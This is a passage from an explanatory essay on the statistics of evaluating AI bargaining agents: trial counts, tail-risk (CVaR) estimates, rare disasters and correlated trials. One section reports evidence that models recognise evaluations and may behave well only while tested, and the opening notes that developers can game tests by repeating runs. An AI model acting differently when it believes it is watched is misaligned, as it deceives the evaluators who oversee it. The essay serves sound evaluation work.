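A developer can also defeat the test by repeating it. An agent with a breakdown rate of exactly 0.5% passes 5% of the time, but if the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one clean run is 40%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may have already adjusted their systems to pass such a test. The evaluator should therefore fix the number of trials in advance, keep the encounters secret and count every run.

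### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two agents usually takes more trials than checking one against a generous limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 4,670 trials per model to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For S and Q, with rates of 0.4% and 0.8%, the formula gives about 5,850 encounters per agent.

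The four invented agents faced only 1,000 encounters each, and the evaluator knew their true rates. In a real test of that size, S would have at least as many breakdowns as Q about 15% of the time. If the evaluator simply compared the observed rate with the 0.5% limit, S would fail about 21% of the time and Q would pass about 19% of the time.

Testing both agents on the same encounters can reduce the number needed to compare them. If Q broke down in every encounter where S did, plus some others, about 2,000 shared encounters would be enough, because S's breakdowns would cancel out. The reduction is smaller if the agents break down in different encounters.

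Testing only with difficult partners can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose such partners make up 2% of an agent's encounters and cause all of its breakdowns. An overall limit of 0.1% then corresponds to a limit of 5% with difficult partners, so 59 clean trials with them are enough instead of 2,995. But the result depends on the 2% figure and on the assumption that ordinary partners never cause a breakdown.

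Kaur makes a related point about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If a method would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. To find out how well a method works, testers have to try it on a model they already know to be unsafe. For bargaining, they would have to build an agent that is prone to fights and check that the difficult partners provoke it.

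### Sixty encounters in the tail

The worst 5% of 1,200 encounters is 60 encounters, and the worst 1% is only 12. For the invented agents, CVaR at α = 5% weighs breakdowns 20 times as heavily as the average does, so its margin of error is 20 times as large too. The table shows approximate 95% margins for a test of 1,200 encounters:

| Agent | Average welfare | CVaR over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
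| P | 8.0 ± 0.8 | −30 ± 16 |
| Q | 8.2 ± 0.5 | −7 ± 10 |
| R | 7.7 ± 0.1 | 1.6 ± 1.8 |
| S | 6.6 ± 0.4 | −0.8 ± 6.9 |

R has the best CVaR, but the evaluator would need about 22,500 encounters per agent to distinguish it reliably from S's. The averages of R and S are easy to tell apart. The averages of P and Q differ by only 0.2, however, so confirming that difference would take about 50,000 encounters per agent.

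At α = 1%, S's score depends on how many of the 12 worst encounters are fights. S's true CVaR is −32, but a test with two fights gives −9 and one with eight gives −58. About a quarter of tests would contain two or fewer fights, or eight or more.

Real negotiations have more than two outcomes, which adds another source of error. The usual estimate of CVaR first locates the edge of the tail and then averages the losses beyond it, and both steps can introduce error (*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, 2020). The averaging is harder if losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a single extreme loss can outweigh many ordinary ones. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds the error in the edge of the tail whether or not losses are heavy-tailed, but its bounds for CVaR require that they are not. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*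 (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) allows heavy tails by ignoring values beyond a cutoff. It still assumes a limit on how heavy the tail is, and a few dozen bad negotiations can hardly confirm that assumption.

### The disaster that is not in the sample

An average is usually easier to estimate than the rate of a rare breakdown, because every encounter contributes to it. *TERMS-Bench* reports a 95% margin of ±0.014 around Opus 4.6's average surplus of 0.694. But this precision can be misleading if most of the expected harm comes from an event that the test is unlikely to include.

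Suppose an agent earns 10 in almost every encounter, but one in 10,000 leads to a disaster worth −200,000. Its true average is about −10. In 89% of tests with 1,200 encounters, the disaster doesn't occur, so the evaluator calculates an average of exactly 10 with no variation. The usual margin of error is therefore zero. CVaR also misses the risk, because the worst 60 encounters are worth 10 each.

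A record of 1,200 encounters without a disaster is still consistent with a disaster rate of up to 0.25%. If a disaster could cause a loss of 200,000, the expected loss could be as high as 500 per encounter. To show that it is at most 1, the evaluator would need about 600,000 trials without a disaster. Showing that a system meets a hard constraint of at most one disaster in 200,000 encounters would take just as many.

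The evaluator may also fail to imagine a type of breakdown that has not yet happened. A standard estimate of this risk is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. If three types have each appeared once in 1,200 encounters, the chance that the next encounter brings a new type is roughly 0.25%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests upper bounds on this chance by drawing random samples of 3,000 from the 4,961 sessions in the SWE-Chat data set. Because the full set is known, each bound can be compared with the true chance. The bounds do not measure how much damage a new type of failure would do.

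### Tail risk outside bargaining

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, provide some evidence, from outside bargaining, that averages can hide differences in the tail. They gave 11 language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, two of them among the 11 tested, graded the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and the paper combines these grades into a harm score for each answer. Higher scores are worse, so CVaR here is the average of a model's highest 5% of scores, from about 45 prompts.

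Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). The 95% intervals for the two CVaR values overlap considerably, so the evidence that they really differ is weak. According to the paper's abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no two models in its main table with averages this close differ by nearly that much. Ranking all 11 models by CVaR instead of average harm swaps only these two.

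The experiment clearly shows that tails are harder to measure than averages. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model with the most harmful answers, the 95% interval is about ±7% for the average but about ±20% for CVaR. Abhishek and colleagues could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models by CVaR, and they recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them. An evaluator of bargaining agents could do the same when the scores are too close to separate.

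### What more trials cannot fix

The evaluator chooses the payoffs for a simulated breakdown, such as the zero that both parties get in *TERMS-Bench*. More trials can give a more precise estimate of how often an agent fails, but they can't show whether a real failure would leave the parties at −70 or −90, a difference that determined whether P or Q had the higher average welfare. Evidence about that has to come from real disputes, such as their legal costs or lost business.

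Trials also have to be independent, and repeated encounters with one partner often are not. Suppose an agent with a true breakdown rate of 0.5% meets 24 partners 25 times each, and results with the same partner have a correlation of 0.1. Under the standard model for such data, which Kaur recommends, the agent has a 23% chance of completing all 600 encounters without a breakdown, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. The evaluator would need 49 partners and 1,225 encounters to bring that chance back down to 5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, where results within a group are perfectly correlated and the group counts as one observation. In that case, 600 encounters with copies of one partner could amount to a single trial.

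Even independent trials only provide evidence about the conditions tested. Breakdown rates depend on an agent's partners, so observing no breakdowns with one population of partners does not put an upper limit on the rate with another unless the evaluator has reason to think the two populations are alike.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so evaluators can't rely on unprompted mentions to detect this awareness.

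*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So a bargaining agent might avoid a fight to look safe, or start one because nobody will be hurt. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If an agent is peaceful only in tests, increasing the number of clean trials from 600 to 30,000 provides no further reassurance.

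### Measuring the agent instead of the dilemma

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that testing language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games provides little evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple, and models probably know them from their training data and react strongly to how they are worded. Current models also pursue goals poorly, so an agent may cooperate only because it is too inept to exploit anyone. Such artificial situations are also easy to recognise as tests.

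Tilli proposes that researchers study properties of agents, such as whether they keep promises when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, resent others' gains, use threats effectively or look for agreements that benefit everyone. Researchers would use many different tasks to measure how strongly an agent has each property, and would separately establish how the property affects the outcomes of interactions between agents. She does not label the properties good or bad, because their effects depend on the context and on the agent's other properties. A later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

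Measuring properties can take far fewer trials than measuring rare breakdowns. If an agent breaks about 10% of the promises that require a sacrifice to keep, around 400 independent trials are enough to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. But an evaluator who wants to predict breakdowns also needs to know how much broken promises contribute to them. Tilli acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties, and that they may overlook an important one.

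She therefore keeps simulations for testing predictions. For example, if researchers predict that difficult negotiations break down 10% of the time with unreliable agents and 5% of the time with reliable ones, about 430 negotiations per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would still have to assume that the same relationship holds among agents whose negotiations break down once in a thousand.
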